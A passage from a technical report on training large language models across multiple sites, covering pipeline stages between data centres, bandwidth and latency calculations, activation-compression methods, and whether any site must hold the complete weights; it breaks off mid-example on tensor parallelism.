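Compression alone reduces the volume of data sent between sites, but not the number of times they have to wait for each other. If the sites still depend on one another at every step, latency matters however short the messages are.

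A site that trains only some of the layers still needs the others. If layer l turns its input h(l−1) into h(l) = f(W(l)h(l−1)), the chain rule makes the gradient for W(l) depend on the weights of every later layer. A site that updates only the first layer therefore needs all the later weights, or needs the sites that hold them to do their part of the calculation at every step. Douillard and colleagues (2025) tested a related scheme on an 18-layer model, in which each site kept 15 layers frozen and trained the other three until the next exchange. The loss rose from 2.67 to 3.21. The sites still had to run the frozen layers, so the scheme would not have provided weight denial.

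A site could train its own layers without the others by using stored activations as input and a substitute loss in place of the rest of the model. But the stored activations would go out of date as the earlier layers changed, and the site would no longer be reducing the loss of the whole model. The DiLoCo experiments did not test this method, so their good results don't show whether it would work.

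A DiLoCo replica could be spread across several sites, since Douillard and colleagues (2023) note that a worker can divide its model among several machines. For example, two groups of four sites could each run a four-stage pipeline and use DiLoCo to synchronize them. Each site would exchange pseudo-gradients only with the site that holds the same stage in the other group, so no site would receive the whole model. But DiLoCo would reduce traffic only between the groups, because activations and gradients would still have to cross between sites within each group at every inner step.

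With these methods, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token still needs a full copy at every site. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. It uses about 35 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, but different tokens need different experts, so the replicas in the Streaming DiLoCo simulation synchronise all 671 billion.

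The exception is a model built of modules that sites can train separately. DiPaCo, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, synchronises each part of the model only among the replicas that use that part. A site can then train for many steps with only the modules it needs, but the developer has to build the model from modules from the start.

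## Dividing the model between layers: pipeline stages at different sites

When each site runs a different pipeline stage, the sites depend on one another in every training step. But the traffic between them is predictable, and good scheduling can hide much of the delay.

### One micro-batch, forward and back

Suppose the example model with 10 billion weights has 40 layers, split evenly among sites A, B, C and D. The software cuts each batch of a million tokens into 125 micro-batches of 8,000 tokens, so that all four sites can work at once. One micro-batch takes this path:

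1. Site A turns each token into a list of 4,000 numbers and runs its ten layers. It sends the output of the tenth layer to site B, which comes to 64 MB at 16 bits per number. It keeps its own internal activations for the backward pass.
2. Sites B and C each run their ten layers on what they receive and pass on their output, also 64 MB.
3. Site D runs the last ten layers and computes the loss, for which it also needs the text, at a few bytes per token.
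4. Site D works backwards through its layers. It obtains a gradient for each of its weights, which it keeps, and a gradient for each number that came from site C, which it sends back to C. These gradients take up another 64 MB.
5. Sites C, B and A do the same in turn.
6. After the last micro-batch, each site adds up the gradients for its own weights and updates them.

The weights, their gradients and the optimizer state never cross the borders between sites.

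Two common practices complicate this split slightly. Developers often cap the size of the gradient across the whole model, which requires each site to report one number, the sum of its squared gradients. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) describes a system that avoids this by giving each stage its own cap. Some models also use a single table of weights both to read tokens in and to score candidates for the next token. Sites A and D would have to share that table, which a developer can avoid by training two separate tables.

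### Traffic across a border

Let r be the number of tokens the pipeline processes per second, d the model's width (the length of the list of numbers for each token) and b the bits per number. The traffic across each border, in each direction, is

r × d × b.

At 100,000 tokens per second, a width of 4,000 and 16 bits, this is 6.4 gigabits per second.

The number of layers does not appear in the formula because each layer takes in and puts out d numbers per token, and everything between a site's first and last layer stays inside the site. A site that holds 50 layers instead of five computes for longer but sends no more data. Yuan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, found that deeper models lose less speed on slow networks for this reason.

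Sending time depends on the number of borders between sites. In Snewin's example, one sequence of about 4,000 tokens produces 67 MB of activations at 32 bits per number, which take about five seconds to send across one border at 100 megabits per second. He estimates three minutes of sending for a forward pass through 32 layers, which assumes a border after every layer. Four sites have only three borders, so the same pass would need about 16 seconds. Compression can reduce this much further. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of up to a hundredfold.

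A pipeline can need less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism. For a batch of T tokens, T × d numbers cross a border in each direction, while two sites in ordinary data parallelism send each other N numbers, one for each weight. The pipeline sends less if T is below N/d, which is 2.5 million tokens for the example model. With a batch of one million tokens, the pipeline sends 8 GB each way per step and data parallelism sends 20 GB.

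*CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) lists N/d for several large models. The ratio is about 25 million tokens for Llama 3 405B and 96 million for DeepSeek-V3, whose many experts add weights without adding width. The paper concludes that a pipeline is generally better between data centres, but it compares pipelines only with replicas that synchronise at every step. DiLoCo with H = 100 would average 0.2 GB per step for the example model, a fortieth of the pipeline's traffic. Preventing any site from holding the complete weights therefore takes much more bandwidth than the best methods that use replicas.

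### The square-cube law

In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) found that pipelines need less communication relative to computation as models grow. They treat a stage as multiplying an n × n matrix of data by an n × n matrix of weights, which takes about n³ operations but produces only n² numbers to send. They call this the square-cube law. Per token in a real model, communication grows in proportion to the model's width, while most of the computation grows with the square of the width.

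The effect on bandwidth follows from a short calculation. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A site that holds Nₛ weights and sustains F operations per second therefore processes F/(6Nₛ) tokens per second, and its traffic at each border is

F × d × b / (6Nₛ).

A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so a stage of l layers has about 12ld². The traffic is then F × b / (72 × l × d). With the same chips, doubling either the width or the number of layers at a site halves the bandwidth the site needs.

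Ryabinin and colleagues measured this on servers with one Nvidia V100 chip each. Every server ran one layer on a single sequence of 512 tokens, with network bandwidth of 500 megabits per second in each direction. The table shows the share of time the chips spent calculating. The delays are round-trip times that the researchers added artificially.

| Layer type | Width | No added delay | 100 ms | 200 ms |
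|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 18% | 3% | 2% |
| "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 32% | 15% | 10% |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 82% | 60% | 49% |

The law holds for a fixed number of chips, and developers of larger models usually buy more of them. Doubling a model's width quadruples its weights. If the developer also quadruples the training data to match, the pipeline has to process four times as many tokens per second to finish in the same number of months. Each token is also represented by twice as many numbers, so the traffic between stages rises eightfold. A larger model is therefore easier to split among a given set of machines, but frontier training on a fixed schedule still needs faster links as models grow.

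### Idle time and delay

A pipeline starts empty. Site D has nothing to do until the first micro-batch reaches it, and site A runs out of new work before the last gradients come back. Suppose each of S stages takes the same time t for the forward and backward passes of one micro-batch, and the batch has m micro-batches. In a simple schedule, which runs all the forward passes and then all the backward passes, the batch takes (m + S − 1)t. Each stage works for mt of that, so its idle share is

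(S − 1)/(m + S − 1).

With four stages, this is 27% for eight micro-batches and 9% for 32.

Now let each message take a time c to travel between neighbouring sites. The first micro-batch crosses S − 1 borders on the way forward, and the last gradients cross the same borders on the way back. The other messages travel while the sites are busy, provided that each link can send a micro-batch at least as fast as the sites can process one. Distance then adds only 2(S − 1)c per batch, and the idle share becomes

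(S − 1)(t + 2c) / [mt + (S − 1)(t + 2c)].

With t = 0.3 seconds and a London–New York delay of 28 milliseconds between consecutive stages, the idle share rises from 27% to 31% for eight micro-batches, and from 9% to 10% for 32. The delay adds 168 milliseconds to each training step, or almost two days over a million steps.

The simple schedule uses a lot of memory, because each site has to store the activations of all m micro-batches until their gradients return. Engineers therefore often use a schedule called 1F1B ("one forward, one backward"), in which a site soon begins to alternate between forward and backward passes. The site can discard activations sooner, so it needs to hold them for only about as many micro-batches as there are stages. This works well inside one building, but a site has to wait for a gradient before it starts another forward pass, and over a long link that gradient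 arrives late. Chen and colleagues show that the chain of calculations that determines the length of the step then crosses between data centres a number of times proportional to m, so the total delay from these crossings grows with the number of micro-batches.

The remedy is to let the sites run further ahead. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, calculate that ΔN extra forward passes at the start can hide a delay of

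ΔN × (T_F + T_B)/2,

where T_F and T_B are the times for one forward and one backward pass. When the two passes together take 0.3 seconds, one extra micro-batch hides up to 150 milliseconds, more than enough for an Atlantic crossing. Each extra micro-batch uses more memory, since the site has to store the activations of all its layers for it. Recomputing the activations during the backward pass saves memory but repeats most of the forward pass.

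Adding micro-batches of the same size makes the batch larger, and beyond some point a larger batch makes each token less useful for training. Shrinking the micro-batches keeps the batch size constant, but each one may then be too small to use the chips fully, as Dai and colleagues observed in their measurements.

Asynchronous updates avoid some of the waiting without a larger batch. A site can update its weights while it works on later micro-batches, but the gradients it applies were computed with slightly older weights. In a pipeline that updates after every micro-batch, the first of S stages makes S − 1 updates between sending a micro-batch forward and receiving its gradient. Long links increase this number because more micro-batches are in transit.

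SWARM can use a mild form of this, in which each machine performs one update while it processes the next batch. Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud machines and compared it with an ordinary data-parallel run on 128 A100 chips. The learning curves were similar, which is encouraging for short update delays. But the model had only three stages, so the result doesn't show how well a deep pipeline would learn from much older gradients.

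### Tests on simulated links

Yuan and colleagues ran an early test of pipelines on a worldwide network. They measured the connections between eight Amazon cloud regions, from Oregon to Tokyo and Frankfurt, and imposed the same delays and bandwidths on 64 V100 chips. The links between regions had delays of 10 to 250 milliseconds and carried 0.3 to 1.3 gigabits per second. They used models based on a GPT-3 design with 1.3 billion weights.

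Their software searched for a good assignment of stages to machines, putting the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. This made training up to 2.7 times as fast as it was with a random assignment. On the worldwide network, the full system was 3.8 to 4.8 times as fast as the training systems Megatron and DeepSpeed, and 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than those systems running in a data centre. However, the researchers did not complete a training run, and they measured speed on machines that never failed. Their search also didn't limit how many different stages one region could receive. A run designed to keep every region from holding the complete weights would have to add this limit, which might slow training.

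SWARM was designed for unreliable machines, so it has many machines at each stage and can send each micro-batch to any of them. Queues of incoming and outgoing work keep the chips busy during delays. In a test with four stages of GPT-3-sized layers, adding delays of around 100 milliseconds slowed SWARM by 11%, compared with 33% for GPipe, a conventional pipeline system.

In the harder 400-machine test, SWARM reached 92% of the speed it would have had with a perfect network, but its model reused the same layer 16 times within each stage, and it compressed messages to 8 bits per number. With ordinary layers, the same machines reached only 46%. These results, like Yuan and colleagues', come from older hardware. Newer chips calculate faster and so need more bandwidth to avoid idling.

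CrossPipe's software measures how long each calculation and message takes, then reorders the work to fill idle time. Chen and colleagues tested it on the Alps supercomputer by delaying the messages that would cross between data centres. Each of the pipeline's eight stages took 38 milliseconds for a forward pass. The table gives the seconds per micro-batch for 1F1B and the best of the reordered schedules. On the slow links, each message took 76 milliseconds to transmit, on top of the latency.

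| Simulated links | 1F1B | Reordered, same memory and batch size | Reordered, twice the activation memory and batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two centres, no delay | 0.151 | 0.119 | 0.108 |
| Two centres, 76 ms latency, fast link | 0.242 | 0.148 | 0.115 |
| Two centres, 76 ms latency, slow link | 0.321 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| Four centres, 76 ms latency, slow links | 0.359 | 0.268 | 0.178 |

With the extra memory and larger batch, 76 milliseconds of latency reduced speed by only about 6% on a fast link, but the slow link still made each micro-batch take a third longer. A schedule can give the sites other work while a message is travelling, but if the link takes longer to send each micro-batch than the sites take to process it, messages will queue up however the work is ordered.

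A separate simulation of Llama 3 405B in two data centres had similar results. Latencies from 4 to 128 milliseconds had little effect, because each stage took about 109 milliseconds for a forward pass. Bandwidth mattered much more. Even with a link of 64 gigabytes (512 gigabits) per second, the pipeline took 1.3 times as long as in a single data centre. At 4 gigabytes per second, the pipeline was up to three times as fast as data parallelism, but the comparison was again with a version that synchronised at every step.

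Schedulers can also account for the state of the network. *CBA* (2025), which plans pipeline work and optical connections together, shortened training steps by up to 31% in simulations.

### Tests over long fibre

Dai and colleagues tested GeoPipe on 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data-centre regions, connected by 120-kilometre optical links with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second. They trained models of 13 and 72 billion weights, and only pipeline traffic crossed between regions. Compared with 1F1B, their schedule cut the share of time that chips sat idle by up to 79%, but shortened each training step by only about 9%. These figures imply that the chips were idle for only about a tenth of the time under 1F1B.

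China Telecom has run larger tests with 1,024 chips. According to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*, the company trained a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights through 120 kilometres of installed fibre. Pipeline parallelism and data parallelism each reached more than 95% of the speed of centralised training. According to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*, both data centres are in Tianjin, with several loops of fibre between them, so the sites may be much closer together than 120 kilometres.

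In a later pilot, the company trained a model with 177 billion weights over a 500-kilometre loop between Tianjin and Beijing. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports that training, using both pipeline and data parallelism, ran at 97 to 99% of its speed in a single data centre. The link carried 3.2 terabits per second, one thirty-second of the bandwidth on the computing side. These figures are the operator's own claims. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, report a similar performance loss of 3% for 1,024 chips in two data centres 120 kilometres apart. Their result supports training over long fibre in general, rather than pipelines in particular.

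Looped fibre is a fair test of latency, since a signal takes the same time to travel 500 kilometres of cable whether or not the cable doubles back. But that delay is only 2.5 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time a signal takes to cross the Atlantic. The tests also had terabits of dedicated capacity and specialised equipment to prevent packet loss. Based on these results, a pipeline among neighbouring countries with good fibre looks practical. The evidence for pipelines that send uncompressed activations between continents still comes mainly from simulated delays. Ramasinghe and colleagues split the layers of an 8-billion-weight model among four regions over the internet, but they relied on heavy compression.

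### Several copies of a stage

When developers run several copies of a pipeline, the copies of each stage must combine their updates, but they don't need to exchange weights with other stages.

The simplest way to prevent any site from holding the complete weights is to keep all copies of a given stage at one site. Chen and colleagues use this layout for their pipelines between data centres. Each centre synchronises its own stages internally, and only activations and their gradients travel between centres. A site can then add thousands of chips without receiving any more of the model. But the extra chips process more tokens per second, so traffic between sites grows in proportion.

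Different sites can also hold copies of the same stage. Suppose eight sites form two four-stage pipelines, and each pipeline processes half of the million-token batch. Each stage of the example model has 5 GB of 16-bit weights, so if the two sites holding a stage average their gradients at every step, each sends the other 5 GB. Neighbouring stages in each pipeline send 4 GB of activations each way per step, so synchronising the copies would be a substantial part of the total traffic.

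DiLoCo can remove most of the traffic between holders of the same stage. If they exchange pseudo-gradients for that stage alone every 100 steps, they send an average of 50 MB per step. The stages could also synchronise at different times if a developer made each fragment in Streaming DiLoCo match a stage.

If the copies of a stage synchronise only rarely, the pipelines probably need to be fixed. Between synchronisations, the two copies of stage B adapt to different versions of stage A, so a micro-batch that switched pipelines halfway would reach layers trained on somewhat different activations. SWARM lets any copy of a stage feed any copy of the next, which works best when the copies' weights stay similar.

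In Snewin's system, which builds on SWARM, machines can maintain copies of one stage without receiving the other stages' weights. Machines average gradients only with others at the same stage, and a newcomer downloads only that stage's weights and optimizer state. Separate coordinating programs, called trainers, pass activations between stages. A trainer holds no weights, but it handles the activations at every stage boundary, so a coalition would have to decide which host should run it.

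SWARM would break weight denial over time, because it moves machines to whichever stage is short of capacity. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated the benefit of doing this using 32 hours of records from their unreliable cloud machines. With moves every five minutes, the pipeline ran at 96% of the best possible speed. When machines stayed where they were, it ran at 83%, and had fallen to 45% by the last hour. That slowdown would be hard to accept in a volunteer network, but data centres under contract should lose machines far less often and could replace them within the same site.

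## Compressing what pipeline stages send each other

Pipeline stages can send each other less data by using fewer bits per number or fewer numbers per token. Researchers report reductions from about twofold to more than a hundredfold. The largest reductions would make it feasible to run pipelines over home internet connections. But compression can make the trained model worse, and this is harder to avoid when compressing activations than when compressing gradients.

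### Why activation errors accumulate

Sites that hold replicas compress their updates only after computing them. Compression introduces different errors at each site, so the errors partly cancel when the sites average their updates. A site can also save what compression left out of an update and send it later, as in SparseLoCo.

Pipeline stages hold different layers, so they have no parallel versions of the same activations to average. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that the next stage takes the compressed activations as its input. An error in those activations affects every later layer, and then the gradients that return through those layers.

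Compressing activations can bias the gradient even when the compression errors average zero. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees* that nonlinear layers cause this bias. Suppose the sender rounds an activation of 1 to 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that the average is still 1. If the later layers turn an activation x into a loss of x³, the correct gradient is 3x² = 3, but the two rounded values give gradients of 0 and 12, which average 6. Averaging over more examples does not remove the bias.

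Ramasinghe and colleagues prove that compression errors can grow exponentially with depth if the weights and activations are large enough. Real models seem to do better than this worst case. When Janson and colleagues divided a model with a billion weights into eight stages instead of four, the number of compressed borders rose from three to seven, but the extra loss from their compression method rose only from 1.4% to 2.0%. A model split among four sites has only three compressed borders, however deep it is.

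### Fewer bits per number

Rounding numbers to fewer bits is called quantisation. AQ-SGD, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, rounds the changes in activations instead of the activations themselves:

1. The first time the sites process a training example, the sender transmits its activations, a, in full. Both sites store them as m.
2. When the example comes up again, the sender rounds the difference between the new activations and the stored ones, and transmits Q(a − m), where Q stands for the rounding.
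3. Both sites update their stored copy, m ← m + Q(a − m), and the receiver uses the result as its input.

As training settles, the activations change less from one pass to the next, so the rounding errors shrink. Wang and colleagues used this method to fine-tune (train further) models of up to 1.5 billion weights, with 2 to 4 bits per activation. They report that training ran up to 4.3 times as fast on slow networks with no loss of quality, whereas rounding the activations directly failed.

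AQ-SGD does not suit training from scratch, because a model often sees each example only once and the sites would then have no earlier activations to subtract. Storage would be a problem even with repeated passes. For the example model with 10 billion weights, the activations of a trillion tokens would fill 8 petabytes on each side of every border.

*TAH-QUANT* (2025) presents a method that needs no stored activations. The sender handles each token as follows:

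1. It cuts the token's activations into tiles of 64 numbers and gives each tile its own scale, so that one extreme value can't spoil the precision of the rest.
2. It measures how evenly the values in each tile are spread. The most even 80% of tiles get 4 bits per number and the others get 3.
3. If the largest value in a tile is more than twice the next largest, the sender multiplies the tile by a matrix of plus and minus ones, suitably scaled. This spreads the extreme value over all 64 positions.
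4. It rounds the numbers and sends them with the scales. The receiver reverses the steps.

With the scales included, this takes about 4.4 bits per number, a 3.6-fold saving over 16 bits. Settings that used 2 bits were unstable.

The gradients sent back through the pipeline are harder to compress. The researchers normally rounded them to 6 or 8 bits with a simpler method, but in one long run the loss became an invalid number after about 1.9 billion tokens. Resuming from a checkpoint with 10-bit gradients fixed the problem, but at that setting total traffic in both directions falls only 2.2-fold. The full TAH-Quant method kept training stable with 4-bit gradients in a test of only 600 steps.

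On links deliberately slowed to 100 megabits per second, fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-weight model ran at 4,045 tokens per second with TAH-Quant, 3,310 with AQ-SGD and 751 with uncompressed 32-bit numbers. But even cutting each number from 16 bits to one would shrink the data only 16-fold, so larger savings require sending fewer numbers.

### Subspace Networks

Ramasinghe and colleagues reduce each token's activations to a short list of numbers from which the next site can rebuild the full activations. Their method, Subspace Networks, relies on each transformer layer adding its results to its input instead of replacing it. The activations sent between sites are therefore the sum of the token's starting values and everything the layers have added.

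Each layer adds to this sum through two projection matrices, one after the attention step (which combines information from different tokens) and one after the feed-forward step (which processes each token separately). Each matrix's output is a weighted sum of its rows, so if the rows of all these matrices lie in one small subspace, everything the layers add lies there too.

Let d be the model's width and k the dimension of the subspace. The columns of a d × k matrix U are perpendicular, have length one and span the subspace. A token's activations are

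x = p + e + s,

where p depends on the token's position, e is the token's entry in a fixed table, and s is everything else. Every site has U and the fixed table and knows the tokens, so it can work out p and e for itself. The sender transmits

z = (x − p − e)U,

and the receiver calculates

x = zUᵀ + p + e.

The second formula recovers x exactly because s lies in the subspace, which means that sUUᵀ = s.

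For example, in a model of width 3 with a one-dimensional subspace, let U be the column (0.6, 0.8, 0), p be zero, and the token's fixed entry be (1, 0, 2). If the activations are (4, 4, 2), the sender subtracts the fixed entry to get (3, 4, 0) and transmits one number, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The receiver multiplies 5 by (0.6, 0.8, 0) to get (3, 4, 0), then adds the fixed entry to recover (4, 4, 2). If the layers had added (3, 4, 1) instead, the compression would have lost the final 1.

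In their main tests, Ramasinghe and colleagues used a width of 4,096 and a subspace of 40 dimensions. For each token, the sender reduces 4,096 numbers to 40, and the receiver rebuilds all 4,096. At 16 bits per number, this cuts the data sent from 8,192 bytes to 80, a 102-fold reduction, or 98-fold if the sender adds a four-byte number to identify the token.

The backward pass works the same way. The site that received the activations has a gradient g of 4,096 numbers and sends back the 40 numbers gU, which the other site expands to gUUᵀ. This discards the part of the gradient outside the subspace, but that part could only have moved the earlier projection matrices out of the subspace, which the method does not allow.

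Training has to keep the matrices within the subspace. A modified version of AdamW does this for the feed-forward projections. For the attention projections, the software removes any part outside the subspace after each step. Every 500 steps, it turns the subspace slightly towards the directions in which the gradient is being lost and sends the new U to all sites.

Sharing U and the fixed table does not break weight denial, because training never changes the table and U contains only 164,000 numbers. However, each host can tell from U which subspace the other sites' projection matrices lie in.

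The rebuilding is exact only for a model restricted in this way, and the restriction is severe. In a standard layer, the projection matrices make up 5d² of the 12d² weights, and confining their rows to 40 of 4,096 dimensions removes 99% of their degrees of freedom. Ramasinghe and colleagues justify the restriction by showing that the effective rank of these matrices (roughly, the number of directions they use) falls sharply in ordinary training. This suggests some restriction is harmless, but not that 40 dimensions are enough.

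Janson and colleagues also question whether the activations stay in the subspace. When they removed the compression from trained Subspace Networks, the loss rose by 3.4 to 8.3, in some cases to worse than random guessing. If the activations had stayed in the subspace, removing the compression should have made no difference.

### Residual Bottleneck Models

*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) builds the compression into the model itself. The sending stage ends with an encoder, a small network that compresses 4,096 numbers 128-fold, into 32. The receiving stage begins with a decoder that expands them back to 4,096. The encoder and decoder train with the rest of the model, so this method needs neither a modified optimizer nor a fixed subspace. In a model with 2 billion weights and seven borders, the encoders and decoders add 3.3% to the number of weights.

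Each layer's input passes unchanged to the next layer along a direct path, which helps gradients reach the early layers. A plain encoder and decoder would interrupt this path, so a Residual Bottleneck Model (ResBM) keeps a narrow version of it. The sender adds the first 32 numbers of its direct path to the encoder's output and sends the 32 sums. The receiver passes them to the decoder and also pads them with zeros to continue the direct path.

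Aboudib and colleagues found that ResBM learned better than their implementation of Subspace Networks when both used the same optimizer. ResBM also did better with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads its updates more evenly over different directions, than with AdamW. They attribute this to Muon making fuller use of the few dimensions that pass between stages.

### Learned subspaces

The method of Janson and colleagues from June 2026, called MAPL, gives each border its own subspace and learns it during training. The sender subtracts a learned offset o for the token and transmits

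z = (x − o)A,

where A is a learned matrix with perpendicular columns of length one. The receiver calculates zAᵀ + o′, where o′ is its own learned offset for the same token. After each training step, the sender updates A, makes its columns perpendicular again and sends the new version to its neighbour. Without that correction, a learned matrix did worse than a fixed random one.

Unlike Subspace Networks, MAPL leaves the layers' weights unrestricted, and this seems to matter more than learning the subspace. On a 150-million-weight model with fourfold compression, MAPL raised the loss by 0.8%, a version with a fixed random A raised it by 1.2%, and Subspace Networks raised it by 8.4%. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined Subspace Networks with SparseLoCo. At eightfold compression, its extra loss also fell, from 5.5% to 3.8%, when the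 attention projections were no longer forced into the subspace.

Janson and colleagues also measured how compressible the activations are in an uncompressed model of width 1,024. After they subtracted the token entries, about 250 dimensions captured 99% of the activations' energy (the sum of their squares). This is consistent with fourfold compression losing little information, whereas hundredfold compression would leave only about ten dimensions.

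Replacing short groups of numbers with the nearest entries in a shared codebook doubled MAPL's compression. However, compression can seriously damage what a model can do even when it raises the loss only slightly. For the billion-weight model, the loss was 2 to 3% higher than in uncompressed training, but the average score on four multiple-choice tests fell from 44% to about 32%, close to guessing.

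### The claim of 100-fold compression at 80 megabits per second

Ramasinghe and colleagues claim that their method allows training over 80-megabit connections, with up to 100-fold compression and no harm to learning. The table lists this alongside the other tests. Token counts marked "about" are calculated from the reported speed and training time.

| Method and source | Weights | Training tokens | Compression | Link | Result against uncompressed training |
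|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ-SGD, Wang and colleagues | Up to 1.5 billion | Fine-tuning, repeated passes | 2–4 bits per activation | Slow networks; later tests throttled to 0.1–1 Gb/s | No reported loss of quality |
| TAH-Quant, *TAH-QUANT* | 1.2 billion | 6 billion | 3.6× for activations | One server, no slow link | Perplexity 20.64 against 20.67 |
| Subspace Networks, Ramasinghe and colleagues | 2 billion | About 26 million | 100× | 80 Mb/s, simulated | Perplexity 23.01 against 23.08 |
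| Subspace Networks, same source | 640 million | 12 billion | 100× (standard setting) | Simulated | Perplexity 12.53 against 12.61 |
| Subspace Networks, same source | 8 billion | – | 100× | 60–350 Mb/s, real internet | Similar training curve |
| Subspace Networks, Obeidi and colleagues | 512 million | 10 billion | 96× | No slow link | Loss 8.1% higher |
| Subspace Networks, Janson and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 billion | 8× | No slow link | Loss 14–15% higher |
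| ResBM, Aboudib and colleagues | 2 billion | 26 billion | 128× | One chip, no link | Perplexity 21.77 against 21.75, with different optimizers |
| ResBM, same source | 2 billion | About 0.3 billion | 100–128× | 80 Mb/s | Loss 3–6% higher |
| MAPL, Janson and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 billion | 8× | No slow link | Loss 1.4–2.0% higher |

The speed results support the claim well. In the 80-megabit simulation, the compressed model trained at 592 tokens per second, almost as fast as an uncompressed one with 100-gigabit links. The 8-billion-weight run is stronger evidence because it used the real internet. Its 32 stages were spread over North America, Europe and Asia, with no two consecutive stages in the same region, so every transfer between stages crossed regions. The compressed run matched the speed of a run inside one cloud region, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

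An 80-megabit-per-second link is also fast enough for larger runs. With 40 numbers per token at 16 bits each, it can carry 125,000 tokens per second, which would be enough to pass a trillion tokens through the example pipeline in about three months.

However, compression was less necessary than the simulation suggests. At 592 tokens per second, uncompressed 16-bit activations need only 39 megabits per second in each direction, less than half the link's capacity. The uncompressed run processed only 36 tokens per second, probably because the chips waited for transfers instead of working on other micro-batches. Better scheduling might have recovered much of the speed without compression.

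The evidence for the claim about learning is much weaker. The 2-billion-weight model saw about 26 million tokens in 12 hours, while the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight gives 40 billion. The capacity lost to the restriction may not yet have mattered that early in training. The 640-million-weight test is better evidence because it ran to the full 12 billion tokens, and the compressed model finished slightly ahead.

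Other groups did not reproduce that result, perhaps partly because of how they set up their experiments. Janson and colleagues trained with Muon, which spreads activations over more dimensions and so makes them harder to compress than the AdamW activations for which Subspace Networks were designed. When they trained the compressed model with AdamW, the extra loss rose to 26%, but their uncompressed baseline still used Muon, so this figure combines the effects of compression and optimizer. Obeidi and colleagues used AdamW and SparseLoCo replicas for both models, which makes theirs the cleaner test.

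Making up for an 8% rise in loss would take about five times the computation, according to the scaling formula that Charles and colleagues fitted for data-parallel training. Making up for MAPL's rise of 1.4 to 2.0% would take 1.3 to 1.5 times the computation. These conversions are rough and may be too pessimistic. With eightfold compression, Obeidi and colleagues cut the loss from 2.84 to 2.78 by training on 20% more tokens, which closed more than half the gap to the uncompressed model's 2.73.

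The penalty may also grow with model size. At eightfold compression, Obeidi and colleagues' results imply that loss increases by about 2% at 178 million weights, 4% at 512 million and 6% at one billion. This is only weak evidence of a trend, because the largest model used a different batch size and fewer replicas, but it is worrying for anyone who hopes to train a frontier model this way.

ResBM's near-identical perplexity may be partly due to the optimizer, because the compressed models used Muon and the baseline used AdamW. Aboudib and colleagues show that Muon makes uncompressed models learn faster, which could hide any harm from compression. In their 80-megabit test, which may have used a throttled link, the AdamW versions of ResBM processed slightly more tokens than the AdamW baseline in 12 hours, but their loss was 5 to 6% higher.

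On this evidence, 100-fold compression makes a pipeline fast enough over a home connection but probably reduces quality substantially. Sites with better links can compress less and avoid most of that loss. Eightfold compression would reduce the example pipeline's traffic from 6.4 gigabits per second to 0.8, which a leased line between data centres can easily carry. Even eightfold compression may not be worthwhile where fibre is available, since a faster link could cost less than the extra computation.

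### Combining whole and split replicas

Obeidi and colleagues designed their system for participants with unequal resources. A site with a fast internal network trains a whole replica without compressing activations. Participants with less hardware form groups. Each group splits one replica into pipeline stages and uses subspace compression between stages. Every replica trains for 50 steps before SparseLoCo combines the updates.

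Compression biases a split replica's updates, and averaging them with updates from whole, uncompressed replicas reduces that bias. If each split replica's update has bias B and a fraction α of the replicas is uncompressed, the average update has bias (1 − α)B. In tests with eight replicas, leaving half uncompressed reduced the extra loss from 8.1% to 7.4% at 96-fold compression, and from 12.4% to 9.8% at 768-fold. The benefit depends on the replicas training separately for long periods between synchronisations. When they synchronised at every step, mixing compressed and uncompressed replicas did slightly worse than compressing them all.

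This arrangement gives up weight denial because each well-connected site holds every layer. The coalition threshold is therefore one, no matter how finely the other participants divide their replicas. The purpose of splitting here is to let weaker machines contribute.

Restoring weight denial would require splitting every replica across sites. If every replica also used compression, the penalty in these tests would be small, at half a percentage point of loss with eightfold compression and 0.7 points with 96-fold. A coalition might avoid even that, because the benefit comes from leaving activations uncompressed, not from keeping a replica at one site. Neighbouring countries with good fibre could share an uncompressed split replica, while more distant sites shared compressed ones. Obeidi and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would still require that no site hold every stage.

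## Dividing the model within layers or by experts

Pipeline parallelism keeps each layer whole at one site, but developers also split models within layers. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside every layer, and expert parallelism distributes the expert sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model. With either method, no site would need to hold the complete weights, but the sites would have to exchange data several times per layer, whereas a pipeline exchanges data only at the few boundaries between stages.

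### One block split between two sites

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block that multiplies a token's activations by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Megatron-LM* (2019), which describes Nvidia's software for training large models, cuts the first matrix by columns and the second by rows.

Take a token with two activations, (1, 2), and a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The first matrix has rows (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and the second has rows (2, 0) and (1, 4). A single chip would get (1, 3) from the first matrix, which the function leaves unchanged, and then 1 × (2, 0) + 3 × (1, 4) = (5, 12). Two sites get the same answer as follows:

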